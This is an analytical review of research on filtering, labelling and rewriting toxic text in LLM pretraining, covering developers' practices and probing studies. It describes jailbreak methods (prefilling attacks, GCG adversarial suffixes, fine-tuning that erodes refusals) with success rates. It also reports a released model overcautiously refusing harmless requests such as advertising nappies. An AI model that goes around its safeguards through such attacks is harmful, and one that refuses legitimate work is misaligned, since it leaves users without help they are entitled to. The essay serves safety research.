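A page that suits any audience scores 0, mild swearing scores 1, a stereotype about a social group scores 3, slurs score 4, and hate speech or threats score 5. The scale covers much more than toxicity. Casual medical or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2, and conspiracy theories score 4.

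Two classifiers scored each text, and the team kept the higher score to miss as little as possible. One was a general language model with seven billion parameters, given the scoring rules in its prompt. The other was a much smaller model trained on about 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled.

The team checked the pair against labels from GPT-4o-mini. Of the texts GPT-4o-mini scored at least 1, the pair also scored 95% at least 1. For scores of at least 3, the figure was 75%. An ordinary profanity checker caught only 3% and 9% of these two groups, though the comparison was unfair because texts such as dubious investment advice seldom contain swearwords. The score determined what happened to a text next, but the pair often got the exact score wrong. Its F1, averaged over the six possible scores, was only 36 out of 100.

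An eight-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the unsafe text so that it explained the harm. Prompts asked for formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a talk between a parent and a child, and the rewriting produced more than 100 billion tokens. Text that scored 4 or 5 also became dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why. The model then turned each dialogue into an article with a moral lesson.

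Rewriting can remove facts and add invented ones, as one published example shows. The original web page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that lynching was a painful part of history connected with racism. The opening of this conversation leaves out the town and the date, and has the victims hanging from trees, which the original doesn't mention. A model trained on the rewrite would learn the moral context along with an invented detail.

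Finally, the team inserted a warning token at about 5% of positions in unsafe text, chosen at random, and never in safe text. During generation, a method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and calculates how likely the warning token is to come next in each. It drops the half where the token is most likely and chooses the most likely text from the rest.

### What each step of the recipe added

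Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The requests came from four public benchmarks and included malware and defamation as well as abusive text, so the measure covers far more than toxic generation.

Every model received the same post-training, in which about a tenth of the examples taught it to refuse harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals, and many developers who download a model will fine-tune it in a similar way.

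The table shows attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning, as treatments are added one at a time. The last column shows average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the team reported it.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All text, untreated | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
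| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning tokens and SafeBeam | about 8% | not reported |

Filtering alone did worse than no filtering. The team attributes this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text it has never seen. That fits the hypothesis behind the 4chan experiment, but the evidence is weak. The gap is five points, with no reported margin of error. The filter was also far stricter than a toxicity filter, removing any page with a mild swearword or an unqualified opinion about shares.

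The gains are clearer in the later steps, but they don't prove that the harmful text itself was useful. Refusals and moral lessons are examples of the behaviour the test measures, so adding them is close to starting safety training early. The ablation doesn't include a model trained on filtered text plus refusals, without the rewritten pages, which might have done nearly as well.

The difference between the models depended heavily on when the team tested them. Straight after pretraining, attack success was 44% for the untreated model and 11% for the model trained with the full recipe. Maini and colleagues describe all the models' rates after safety post-training as near zero, so tests at that stage alone would have shown little benefit from treating the pretraining data. After the mathematics fine-tuning, the untreated model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, while the treated models' rates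 rose only slightly. That increase implies that the untreated model's rate was about 10% before the fine-tuning, which is higher than "near zero" suggests.

Warning tokens also had to be present from pretraining. When the team added them only during fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training, almost four times the rate when the tokens were in the pretraining data. The team tried marking 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% worked best.

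General ability hardly changed in any version. The model trained only on safe text scored 42.7%, 0.1 points below the one trained on the full corpus, which doesn't support the team's worry that filtering makes a model lose much of its knowledge.

### When the treated text enters pretraining

Sam and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Maini's, used the same treated text to study timing. They added it at the start of pretraining, 20% or 60% of the way through, or never, and trained the models only on safe text until that point.

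The pattern for base models was a late start for ordinary generation and an early start for SafeBeam. It held after post-training and mostly held after fine-tuning on mathematics.

| Stage or attack | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
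| Optimised jailbreak | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The last row uses an automatic attack called GCG, which searches for a seemingly nonsensical string that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Here SafeBeam did best with a delayed start, although an early start was best everywhere else. No starting point was best on every test, but safe text alone was never best.

Sam and colleagues suggest that treated text introduced too early may teach a model shallow rules before it has learned enough language to understand them. SafeBeam, however, needs a reliable link between the warning token and harmful text, which a longer training period may strengthen. Sam and colleagues didn't test either explanation. A late start also means less treated text in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. They note that more treated text didn't consistently make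 models safer, which suggests that quantity alone doesn't explain the results.

Average ability varied little, from 37.2% with treated text from the start to 36.1% with safe text only. Accuracy on trivia questions varied more, falling from 12.7% with treated text from the start to 10.0% and 5.8% with the later starts, and it was 6.0% with safe text only. The dialogues in the treated text may have helped mainly by showing the models how to answer a question, since Sam's team gave them no worked examples. In Maini's experiment, filtering lowered the trivia score only from 35.2% to 34.6%, which also suggests that the lower accuracy was not mainly a loss of knowledge.

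Each pretraining run used 32 Nvidia H100 processors for six or seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours. The reported margins of error come from sampling each model's answers five times and don't cover differences between training runs.

### A verdict after every passage

Maini's warning tokens appear at random positions, so one may come before the harmful sentence it is supposed to mark. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 4chan experiment, put the label after the text it describes. They call this method Safety Reflection Pretraining in their paper, *Beyond Safe Data*.

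They split each document into passages of at most 100 words, keeping sentences whole where possible. A small moderation model, Qwen3Guard, labels each passage either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category such as violence, and they insert the label right after the passage. An unsafe label is followed by the end-of-document token, so the model being trained learns to stop there. The post-training data has the same format. The finished model then labels its own answer every few sentences as it writes, without a special generation method.

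The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and tested them with two attacks. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a helpful answer to a harmful request and lets the model continue. The team ran the second attack, GCG, on two sets of requests. The table shows how often the models complied, as judged by another language model.

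| Where the verdicts appeared | Prefilling | GCG, DirectHarm4 | GCG, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from post-training. Adding verdicts only to the pretraining data had no effect on two of the attacks and made the third more successful. The verdicts helped only when post-training taught the model to keep using them, in which case they cut the remaining failures by 40% to 80%.

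Including verdicts in pretraining also improved recognition. The model that had verdicts in both pretraining and post-training identified 91.2% of unsafe responses, against 80.4% for the model that had them only in post-training. However, a smaller share of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct, 94.9% against 97.8%. Filtering worsened recognition in Longpre's experiments, although those tests covered hate speech and these covered harm in general.

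Li, Tang and colleagues also tested the model that Maini's team had released, and found it overcautious. It gave helpful or compliant answers to 88.7% of harmless requests, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary safety-tuned model and 96.0% for Li and Tang's own model. It refused to help advertise nappies, and to write a travel plan for Japan in the style of Shakespeare, on the grounds that the plan would be culturally inappropriate. Maini's team had found no such problem in its own test of 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The two groups used different post-training data, which may explain part of the gap.

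### Filtering, rewriting and verdicts in an invented world

It is hard to say what counts as harmful in real text, so the same team built a small artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counts as harmless, because a patient may need to know about side effects. The reverse statement, that heart failure can be produced with drug B, counts as harmful. The team trained models with 135 million parameters on different versions of these statements, taught them to refuse harmful questions, and then tried to make them answer anyway.

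| Treatment of harmful statements | Prefilling attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewritten with a warning | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Removed, with verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model still gave harmful answers after the harmful statements were removed, because it could infer them by reversing the harmless statements. Rewriting the harmful statements worked worse than removing them. A warning about danger may still connect the drug with the outcome, and the model can learn that connection whatever the tone.

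The researchers also tried removing every mention of a dangerous outcome. Both attacks then almost always failed, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Some of that fall was inevitable because some of the harmless questions were about side effects, which this model had never read about.

The experiment is more informative about dangerous knowledge than about abuse. A model can learn a fact about a drug from its reverse, but an insult has no harmless opposite that would teach the insult as directly. The closest parallel for toxicity is a model that combines ordinary words into abuse, which the experiment doesn't test in its invented world.

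### Rewriting hate speech itself

In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote hate speech while trying to keep its meaning. They started with DynaHate, the dataset that Longpre's team used to test toxicity detection.

The researchers instructed a language model with three billion parameters to rewrite each entry without the toxicity. An instruction alone tends to leave some abuse behind, so they also fine-tuned a smaller model on the original hate speech and ran both models side by side. At every step, they made the main model less likely to choose words to which the smaller model gave a much higher probability. The more the two models' predictions differed, the more words the researchers suppressed and the more strongly they suppressed them.

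The main model produces several versions of each text, some reworded more freely than others. The method scores each version for low toxicity, using the open classifier Detoxify, and for similarity to the original, and keeps the version with the best combined score.

The team then fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text. The table shows the share of ToxiGen prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, and output variety, measured as the number of distinct word pairs relative to length. The ToxiGen figures cover hate about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, the categories in the rewritten text.

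| Model | Toxic output | MMLU | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 18% | 31.8% → 30.8% | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 40.9% → 38.6% | 0.41 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 34.1% → 32.8% | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 39.3% → 35.1% | 0.43 → 0.21 |

Toxicity also fell sharply for hate about disability, which was missing from the rewritten text. For GPT2-XL, it fell from 40% to 19%. The suppression step mattered most. In a simpler version of the method, rewriting by instruction alone lowered GPT2-XL's toxicity only from 54% to 48%, and adding suppression lowered it to 26%.

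As a side effect, the output became about half as varied in every model, and less fluent by the team's measure. MMLU scores fell by one to four points, a larger loss than it appears because guessing scores 25%. Falcon-7B lost over a quarter of its margin above guessing.

Shao and colleagues recommend their rewritten text for pretraining, but they used it only to fine-tune existing models. Their experiment is therefore closer to Gehman's extra training on clean text than to a test of what belongs in a pretraining corpus. They also didn't compare rewriting the hateful entries with deleting them. The models may have become less toxic mostly by copying the rewriter's mild, repetitive style. They used Detoxify both to choose the rewrites and to score the final output, so the scoring could repeat mistakes made in the selection.

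Keeping the meaning of a hateful sentence carries a further risk. A rewrite of a post that calls immigrants parasites might say that immigrants place a burden on others. A classifier would give the rewrite a much lower toxicity score, but a model trained on thousands of such sentences could learn to express contempt politely instead of openly abusing people. The researchers did not read the rewrites systematically to see how often this happened, and they list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

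### What the alternatives cost

All of these methods depend on a classifier, and its mistakes affect each method differently. If a classifier wrongly flags a gay man's account of his wedding, a filter deletes the page. Conditional training keeps the page but labels it as bad, so the model can still learn from it but will tend to avoid the subject when the developer asks for good text. A rewriting model may turn the account into a lesson on a sensitive topic, which could teach the model trained on it that gay weddings need a warning. Labels are the easiest to correct because the original text stays in the corpus, and a developer can score it again before the next training run.

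Labelling and rewriting also take computing power. Maini and colleagues don't give the full amount, but it can be roughly estimated. Training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the same model over it. Scoring 600 billion tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 1.4 times the computation needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on them. Writing 100 billion new tokens with an eight-billion-parameter model would add about a quarter of the training computation.

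The computation needed for scoring matters less for larger models. For one with 100 billion parameters, the same scoring would take just over 2% of the training computation. A smaller classifier also reduces the computation. Running the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard over a corpus would take about an eighth of the computation needed to train even the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A toxicity filter needs a classifier too, so labelling takes almost no more computation than filtering if both use the same scores. Rewriting takes more computation than either.

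The most serious drawback of labels is that the model can still produce toxic text. Someone who leaves out the good token gets a model that has learned from all the abuse in the corpus, and someone who uses the bad token can ask for abuse directly. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the good token to every request, but it can't do that for people who download the model.

In the main fine-tuning tests by Li, Tang and colleagues, the company that owns the model mixes about 30 examples from the model's post-training data into the customer's data and inserts the token that starts a verdict before each answer. In this setup, attack success was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without these two measures, as with a downloaded model, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5%.

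## What have the developers of released models and open corpora decided?

Developers have variously removed, labelled, rewritten or kept toxic text, and few have published an experiment to justify their choice. Many of those who filter target something narrower than toxicity. Their word lists and blocked web addresses mostly catch pornography, so the "filtered" text may still contain plenty of racist argument.

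The table's entries for FineWeb, Llama 3 and the models up to PaLM 2 rely on reviews by Longpre et al. and Arnett et al. A dash means the available accounts give no figure or reason.

| Model or corpus | Year | Treatment of toxic or sexual text | Share removed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 and C4 | 2020 | Word list | 8% of documents, 21% of tokens | – |
| GPT-3, PaLM, LLaMA | 2020–2023 | No toxicity filter | None | – |
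| Gopher | 2021 | Google SafeSearch | – | – |
| LaMDA | 2022 | Classifier | – | – |
| BLOOM | 2022 | Removal of pages dense with words from pornographic spam | – | – |
| PaLM 2 | 2023 | Labels based on Perspective scores, on part of the text | – | – |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | No additional filter | None | Hate-speech classification, risk of erasing groups, easier safety tuning |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Blocked web addresses | – | – |
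| FineWeb | 2024 | Blocked web addresses | – | – |
| Dolma | 2024 | Sentence classifiers for hate and sexual content | In tests, 5.5–7.3% (loose) or 29–35% (strict) | – |
| Common Corpus | 2025 | Celadon classifier, with warnings and rewriting | – | Old texts fall short of modern ethical standards |
| Apertus | 2025 | Classifiers in nine languages | Top 5% of web documents per language | Compliance |
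| Gemma 4 | 2026 | Filter for personal and other sensitive data | – | Privacy |
| Beam | 2026 | Filter for harmful content and personal data | – | Safety at every stage |

The last column is mostly empty. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers who name their filters rarely explain why they chose those filters or what effect the filters had.

### The early filters

Longpre's review covers 17 well-known models, from BERT to LLaMA. All 17 had some kind of quality filter, but only T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM had one for toxicity. GPT-3's developers, for example, filtered for quality by training a classifier on Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, and dropping web pages that looked too different. Quality filtering can also affect toxicity, since Longpre's own quality filters made models somewhat more toxic.

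The word list used for T5 and C4 consists mainly of sexual terms, according to Stranisci and colleagues, who call it the Shutterstock lexicon. The developers of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, also targeted pornography, but they removed a page only if it had a high ratio of words typical of pornographic spam. BLOOM's rule would keep a medical article that uses one such word, while C4's would remove it.

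Sources differ on how DeepMind filtered Gopher's training data. Arnett and colleagues report that the developers used SafeSearch, Google's tool for keeping explicit results out of searches, which mainly catches pornography. *What Are They Filtering Out*, a survey of 55 technical reports, lists Perspective instead. The developers may have used both. Gopher and Chinchilla were also trained partly on C4, so some of their text had already been filtered with the word list.

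LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, is another unclear case. Longpre's review lists a toxicity classifier for it, while the survey describes people writing prompts and labelling the answers for harm. Both may be right, since a developer could train a classifier on such labels, but neither reports how much pretraining text the classifier removed.

For PaLM 2, Google labelled part of the corpus with control tokens generated using Perspective. It used one fixed version of the service, which avoided drift in the scores.

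### Why Meta left the toxic text in

Meta has given the fullest public argument for not filtering. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company used no data from its own users and excluded some sites with a lot of personal information, but did no additional filtering. Meta argues that an unfiltered model should be useful for more tasks, such as hate-speech classification. It also wanted to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", where a filter that targets abuse also removes ordinary text about some groups. It claims that training on unfiltered text let Llama 2-Chat, the chatbot version, learn safe behaviour from fewer examples. Meta accepted that not filtering made the base models riskier and told developers to deploy them only after significant safety tuning.

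Longpre's experiments give some support to the argument about hate-speech classification, although the loss from filtering was usually small. The argument about safety tuning is much weaker as published. Meta says it observed that less heavily filtered models needed fewer examples for safety tuning, but gives no numbers. One of the papers it cites, by Welbl's team, did not apply safety tuning to its filtered models.

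Meta reports that the model learned quickly from demonstrations of safe answers. After collecting a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's choices between its answers. This shows an unfiltered model can be easy to tune, but a filtered one might have been just as easy. Li's 4chan experiment later tested a similar idea, and the benefit depended heavily on the treatment.

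### How toxic was Llama 2's corpus?

Meta also measured how much toxic text it had kept. It fine-tuned HateBERT on ToxiGen, used it to score each line of the English documents in a random 10% sample of the corpus, and averaged the line scores for each document. About 0.2% of the documents scored 0.5 or more.

The figure probably understates abuse, because averaging scores across lines hides abuse in long documents. If the classifier gives four lines of a 40-line forum page a score of 1 for hatefulness and the other 36 a score of 0, the page scores 0.1 and counts as clean. Half the lines would have to be hateful for it to reach 0.5. ToxiGen also contains hardly any swearing, so a classifier tuned on it may miss ordinary insults. Although the figure is far below Gehman's 4.3% for GPT-2's corpus, this doesn't show that Meta's corpus was cleaner, because Gehman used a different classifier, Perspective.

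Llama 2 was trained on two trillion tokens, so if the 0.2% of documents that were toxic were of average length, they came to about four billion tokens. That is nearly twice as much as all the 4chan text in Li's 10% mixture.

Meta then compared its base models with others, using prompts from ToxiGen. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier judged toxic.

| Model family | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
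|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (7B, 13B, 33B, 65B) | 23.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 34B, 70B) | 21.3 | 26.1 | 21.2 | 24.6 |
| Falcon (7B, 40B) | 14.5 | 23.4 | | |
| MPT (7B, 30B) | 22.3 | 22.6 | | |

Llama 2 was no less toxic than its rivals, and Meta speculated that its light filtering might be the reason, but the comparison can't settle that. Llama 1 had no toxicity filter either, so comparing the two generations reveals little about the effect of filtering. Falcon's developers filtered with rules and a list of blocked websites, and the smaller Falcon was the least toxic model tested, but the larger one was about as toxic as the Llama models. Differences in toxicity within a family are as large as most differences between families, so something other than the filter must matter a good deal.

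### Does filtering erase people?

*What Are They Filtering Out* partly tests Meta's worry about erasure. The researchers took five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each and found the names of people who have an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted these people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or "post-colonial", a group that also includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. Then they applied seven filters and counted the losses. The table gives the results for six of the filters, in percent.

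| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Quality, judged against Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality, judged against WebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

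C4's word list removed nearly twice as large a share of mentions of women as of men, which is consistent with a list of sexual terms. The Perspective classifier removed almost nothing, at about the same rate for all four groups. So Meta had good reason to avoid a word list, but a carefully chosen classifier might not have caused the problem Meta feared.

The quality filters removed far more mentions than any toxicity filter, and they removed more mentions of men. The researchers conclude that filtering affects women most, but their figures show this only for the toxicity filters. Their test also covers only people well known enough for Wikidata, so it doesn't measure how the filters treat a blog by an unknown gay teenager, which is closer to the text that Welbl's team found filtered models handling badly.

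### Meta after Llama 2

Meta seems to have moved towards filtering with Llama 3, though secondary accounts differ. Arnett and colleagues report that Meta excluded pages from blocked web addresses. The survey reports that Meta detected toxic text without removing it and used the results in a later safety step. Both could be true, since blocking some sites would still leave toxic text from others.

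*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering as a safeguard for open models, lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as large developers that have mentioned filtering harmful content before training. But "harmful" can cover dangerous technical instructions as well as abuse, so Meta may not have reversed its decision on hate speech.

### Celadon and the problem of old books

Common Corpus consists of about two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Many of its books and newspapers date from the 18th and 19th centuries. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Common Corpus* that models trained on this material untreated would reproduce the harmful language of the time.

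Existing classifiers were little help. Arnett's team, which overlaps with Langlais's, tried one trained on modern web text. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". Errors from scanning old pages make classification even harder.

The team therefore built its own classifier, Celadon. The researchers graded a small set of passages by hand and compared their grades with those of three language models. GPT-3.5 graded too leniently, and Claude 3 Haiku often graded too harshly or refused to answer. Llama 3.1 came closest to the human grades, so the researchers used it to grade two million passages from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. They trained Celadon on about 640,000 of these passages, with extra weight on the toxic ones.

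Celadon is small enough to grade 100,000 texts in five minutes on one Nvidia H100 processor, where Llama took almost three and a half hours. Measured against Llama's grades rather than people's, its accuracy was between 70% and 75%, depending on the category, on a measure that accounts for how rare the higher grades are. The human check on Llama covered only about 15 passages.

The developers add up the five grades and treat each text according to the total.

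| Total grade | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single grade of 3 | Keep unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or a single grade of 3 and nothing else | Add a warning written by Llama 3.1 |
| 7 or more | Have Llama 3.1 rewrite the text |

The warning is written in the language of the original text and uses legal, moral or cultural arguments to explain why the text may be toxic. If Llama finds nothing toxic, it can write that instead, and the developers keep that comment too. They chose lenient cutoffs because public-domain text is scarce and they considered removing too much almost as bad as removing too little.

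Because the grades are added up and no category can contribute more than 3, a text needs points in at least three categories to reach 7. A pamphlet that calls for violence against one race could get 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6. It would go into the corpus with only a warning, while a novel with milder prejudice of several kinds could get a rewrite. Anyone who reuses Celadon might do better to act on the highest single grade.

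Langlais and colleagues also pretrained two small models on Common Corpus. The two did about as well as similar models on multilingual tests of grammar, story completion and everyday reasoning. None of those tests measures toxicity, so the results don't show whether the treatment of old texts helped.

### Apertus and the top 5%

Apertus is a family of open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes their training on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The developers filtered out toxic text as part of "data compliance", along with personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They give no separate argument for removing toxic text.

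For nine languages, including English, Chinese and Polish, the developers trained a small classifier on top of an existing multilingual model. Most of the training examples came from passages Arnett's team had graded. The developers then scored the web documents in each language and removed the 5% with the highest scores. They skipped code, mathematics and two educational collections, which they considered clean enough.

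A percentage cutoff has a practical advantage over a fixed score because the nine classifiers may be calibrated differently. A score of 0.8 might mean one thing in Polish and another in Dutch, whereas the top 5% is always the same share of the text. But the cutoff removes 5% of a language's pages regardless of how many are abusive. If 1% are abusive, at least four fifths of the removed pages would be harmless, and if 10% are, at least half of the abusive pages would stay.

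The training labels are another reason for doubt. The Apertus team counted a passage as toxic if its total grade was above 0, while Arnett's team kept many such passages unchanged. Violence was by far the most common category in the data used to train Celadon, where 36% of passages had a violence grade above 0, compared with about 7% for race or origin. A classifier trained this way may have learned to detect violence more than hate, and could rate a report from a war zone as more toxic than a polite essay arguing that some races are inferior.

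It was also trained mostly on old books and newspapers, then used on modern web pages. Arnett's team had built Celadon because classifiers trained on web text did badly on old books, and the reverse mismatch could also cause errors. The Apertus team chose its classifiers by their accuracy on held-out passages from the training sources, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

Apertus's developers applied no toxicity filter to more than 1,790 of its languages because they had too little text in those languages to discard any. They warn that the model can still generate toxic output. They have published the classifiers and data scripts, so another team could retrain a small model without the filter and measure the difference.

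### Recent models from Google and Reflection

Google has said little about filtering in several reports. For the first Gemma models, it described "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content", which the survey quotes as an example of how vague such descriptions have become. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions filtering the training data for certain personal information and "other sensitive data" to protect privacy. Google reports that the finished models rarely broke its content policies, even in tests without safety filters. That result reflects every stage of training, so it can't show what the data filter contributed.

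Reflection, which released its first open-weight model in 2026, gives much more detail about filtering for quality than about filtering for harm. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it says that it filtered out harmful content and personal data before pretraining Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens.

After removing duplicates, Reflection had 47 trillion tokens of general English web text. Simple rules cut this to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier cut it to 6.7 trillion, about a seventh of the deduplicated text. Quality filtering on that scale probably changes the amount of abusive text in a model's training data more than a 5% toxicity filter does.

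Reflection tested its quality classifier on a small set of difficult pages, some of them well written but on taboo subjects, to check that the classifier scored the writing and not the topic. Reflection's ranking may still favour some kinds of toxic text over others, since a fluent extremist essay is more likely to pass than a badly spelled insult.

### Which choices did developers test?

Reflection tested its data choices on a series of models of increasing size, up to six billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for each token). It accepted a change if the models reached the same loss with clearly less computation. In one test, the best share of English web text to keep grew with model size, from the top three of 20 quality bands for the smallest models to the top six for the largest. Reflection kept the top nine for Beam because it was much larger than any of the test models.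 This suggests that a filter tuned on a small model may be too strict for a large one, although the test concerned quality rather than toxicity. Such tests also wouldn't show whether a model had become worse at recognizing toxic text, because they mainly measure how well it predicts text.

*Dolma*'s developers tested their toxicity filter, but only for its effect on general abilities. They also checked how their classifier treated different dialects of English, which the survey describes as a rare attempt to see whom a filter affects.

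The other decisions in the table are supported mainly by argument or by other people's experiments. Meta relied on earlier papers and an observation without figures. The Apertus team ran detailed comparisons of its architecture and optimiser but presented its 5% cutoff without one. Arnett's team gave careful reasons for its thresholds but no evidence from a trained model. This is understandable, since a large pretraining run is too expensive to repeat without the filter. However, training a pair of models with one or two billion parameters is much cheaper, and Longpre's study had already shown in 2023 what such a comparison could measure.

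### Developers who say nothing

The survey lists ten models whose reports don't mention filtering for harm, among them Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral and Amazon's Nova. *Dolma* concluded in 2024 that its developers knew "next to nothing" about the data behind Claude. The survey classifies the first Qwen report, unlike DeepSeek-V3's, as describing a toxicity classifier, so Chinese developers differ from one another, as American ones do.

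The survey was based on searches of each report for words such as "toxic", "filter" and "hate", so it would miss a developer that filtered toxic text without writing about it. Some entries on the list are also uninformative. Alpaca, for instance, is a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, so its makers had no pretraining corpus of their own to filter.

This lack of disclosure limits what outsiders can learn from released models. If Claude recognised hate speech better than Gemma, nobody outside the two companies could tell whether the pretraining data contributed. Researchers can compare models whose training data is public, such as OLMo (trained on Dolma) and Apertus, but these differ in size, languages and training methods as well as in their filters.

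## Does safe behaviour require knowledge of harmful content?

Much of the case against filtering rests on the idea that a model has to know about harm in order to avoid it. Meta gave a version of this argument for Llama 2, and the 4chan experiment was partly a test of it. Rathi and Radford cite an early version from *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), a blog post by Jeff Wu about training an anti-racist language model. In full, the argument runs like this:

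1. To refuse harmful requests, warn about dangers or moderate what people write, a model must recognise harm.
2. A model learns to recognise harm from examples of it.
3. Filtering removes those examples.
4. Filtering therefore makes models less safe.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true, because recognising harm is only one part of safety. A language model's ability to recognise harmful text is separate from its ability to produce it, just as a customs officer can spot a forged passport without being able to make one. A model may also be able to produce harmful text without being inclined to. A filter can weaken both abilities and the inclination at once.

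### Models that recognise harm but don't refuse

A model that recognises a harmful request doesn't always refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for recognition and refusal inside three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the user's request and again after the markers that close the user's turn. They focused on cases where a model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

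At the end of the request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when a model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. After the markers that close the request, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Leaving those markers out of the prompt lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96–100% to 59–85%.

The team then calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activations along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers asked the model whether harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".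 The refusal direction therefore seems to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of the request.

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with harmful requests while leaving its internal representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness scores barely changed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three models fine-tuned on 300 harmful examples. The models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests in one test, but probes could still rank a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time.

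Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so their result shows that the information was still there but not that the model used it as before. A probe may also pick up differences in vocabulary between the two sets of requests. Neither team varied the pretraining data, so their results don't show whether a model trained on filtered text would represent harm as clearly internally.

These experiments weaken the argument for including harmful text in pretraining. A model needs to recognise harm to refuse the right requests, and moderation consists mostly of recognising it. But some unsafe models seem to recognise harm well and answer anyway, and more harmful text in pretraining wouldn't obviously fix that.

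### Refusing, warning and moderating need different knowledge

In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, a filtered model that had read almost nothing about medicine learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one. This is evidence against the view that a model needs examples of a subject to recognise questions about it.

That happened only when a placeholder replaced each medical word. The researchers also trained a model that could read the medical words as context but was never trained to predict them, and it refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. This fits their explanation that the model trained with placeholders learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar, since medical words were more familiar to the model that had read them.

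Li, Tang and colleagues also found that refusals don't depend on harmful examples in pretraining. In their invented world of drugs, fine-tuning taught every model to refuse direct harmful requests, including the one whose pretraining text contained no harmful statements. The models differed only when the researchers attacked them.

Refusing is the easiest of the three tasks, though. A model only needs to recognise the subject to refuse every question about medicine, but to warn someone about a dangerous combination of drugs, it has to know the danger. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models' answers to health questions were 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's in the main text of their paper, and up to 20 times less correct in a caption. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A company could safely use such a model to book appointments,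 but not to give medical advice.

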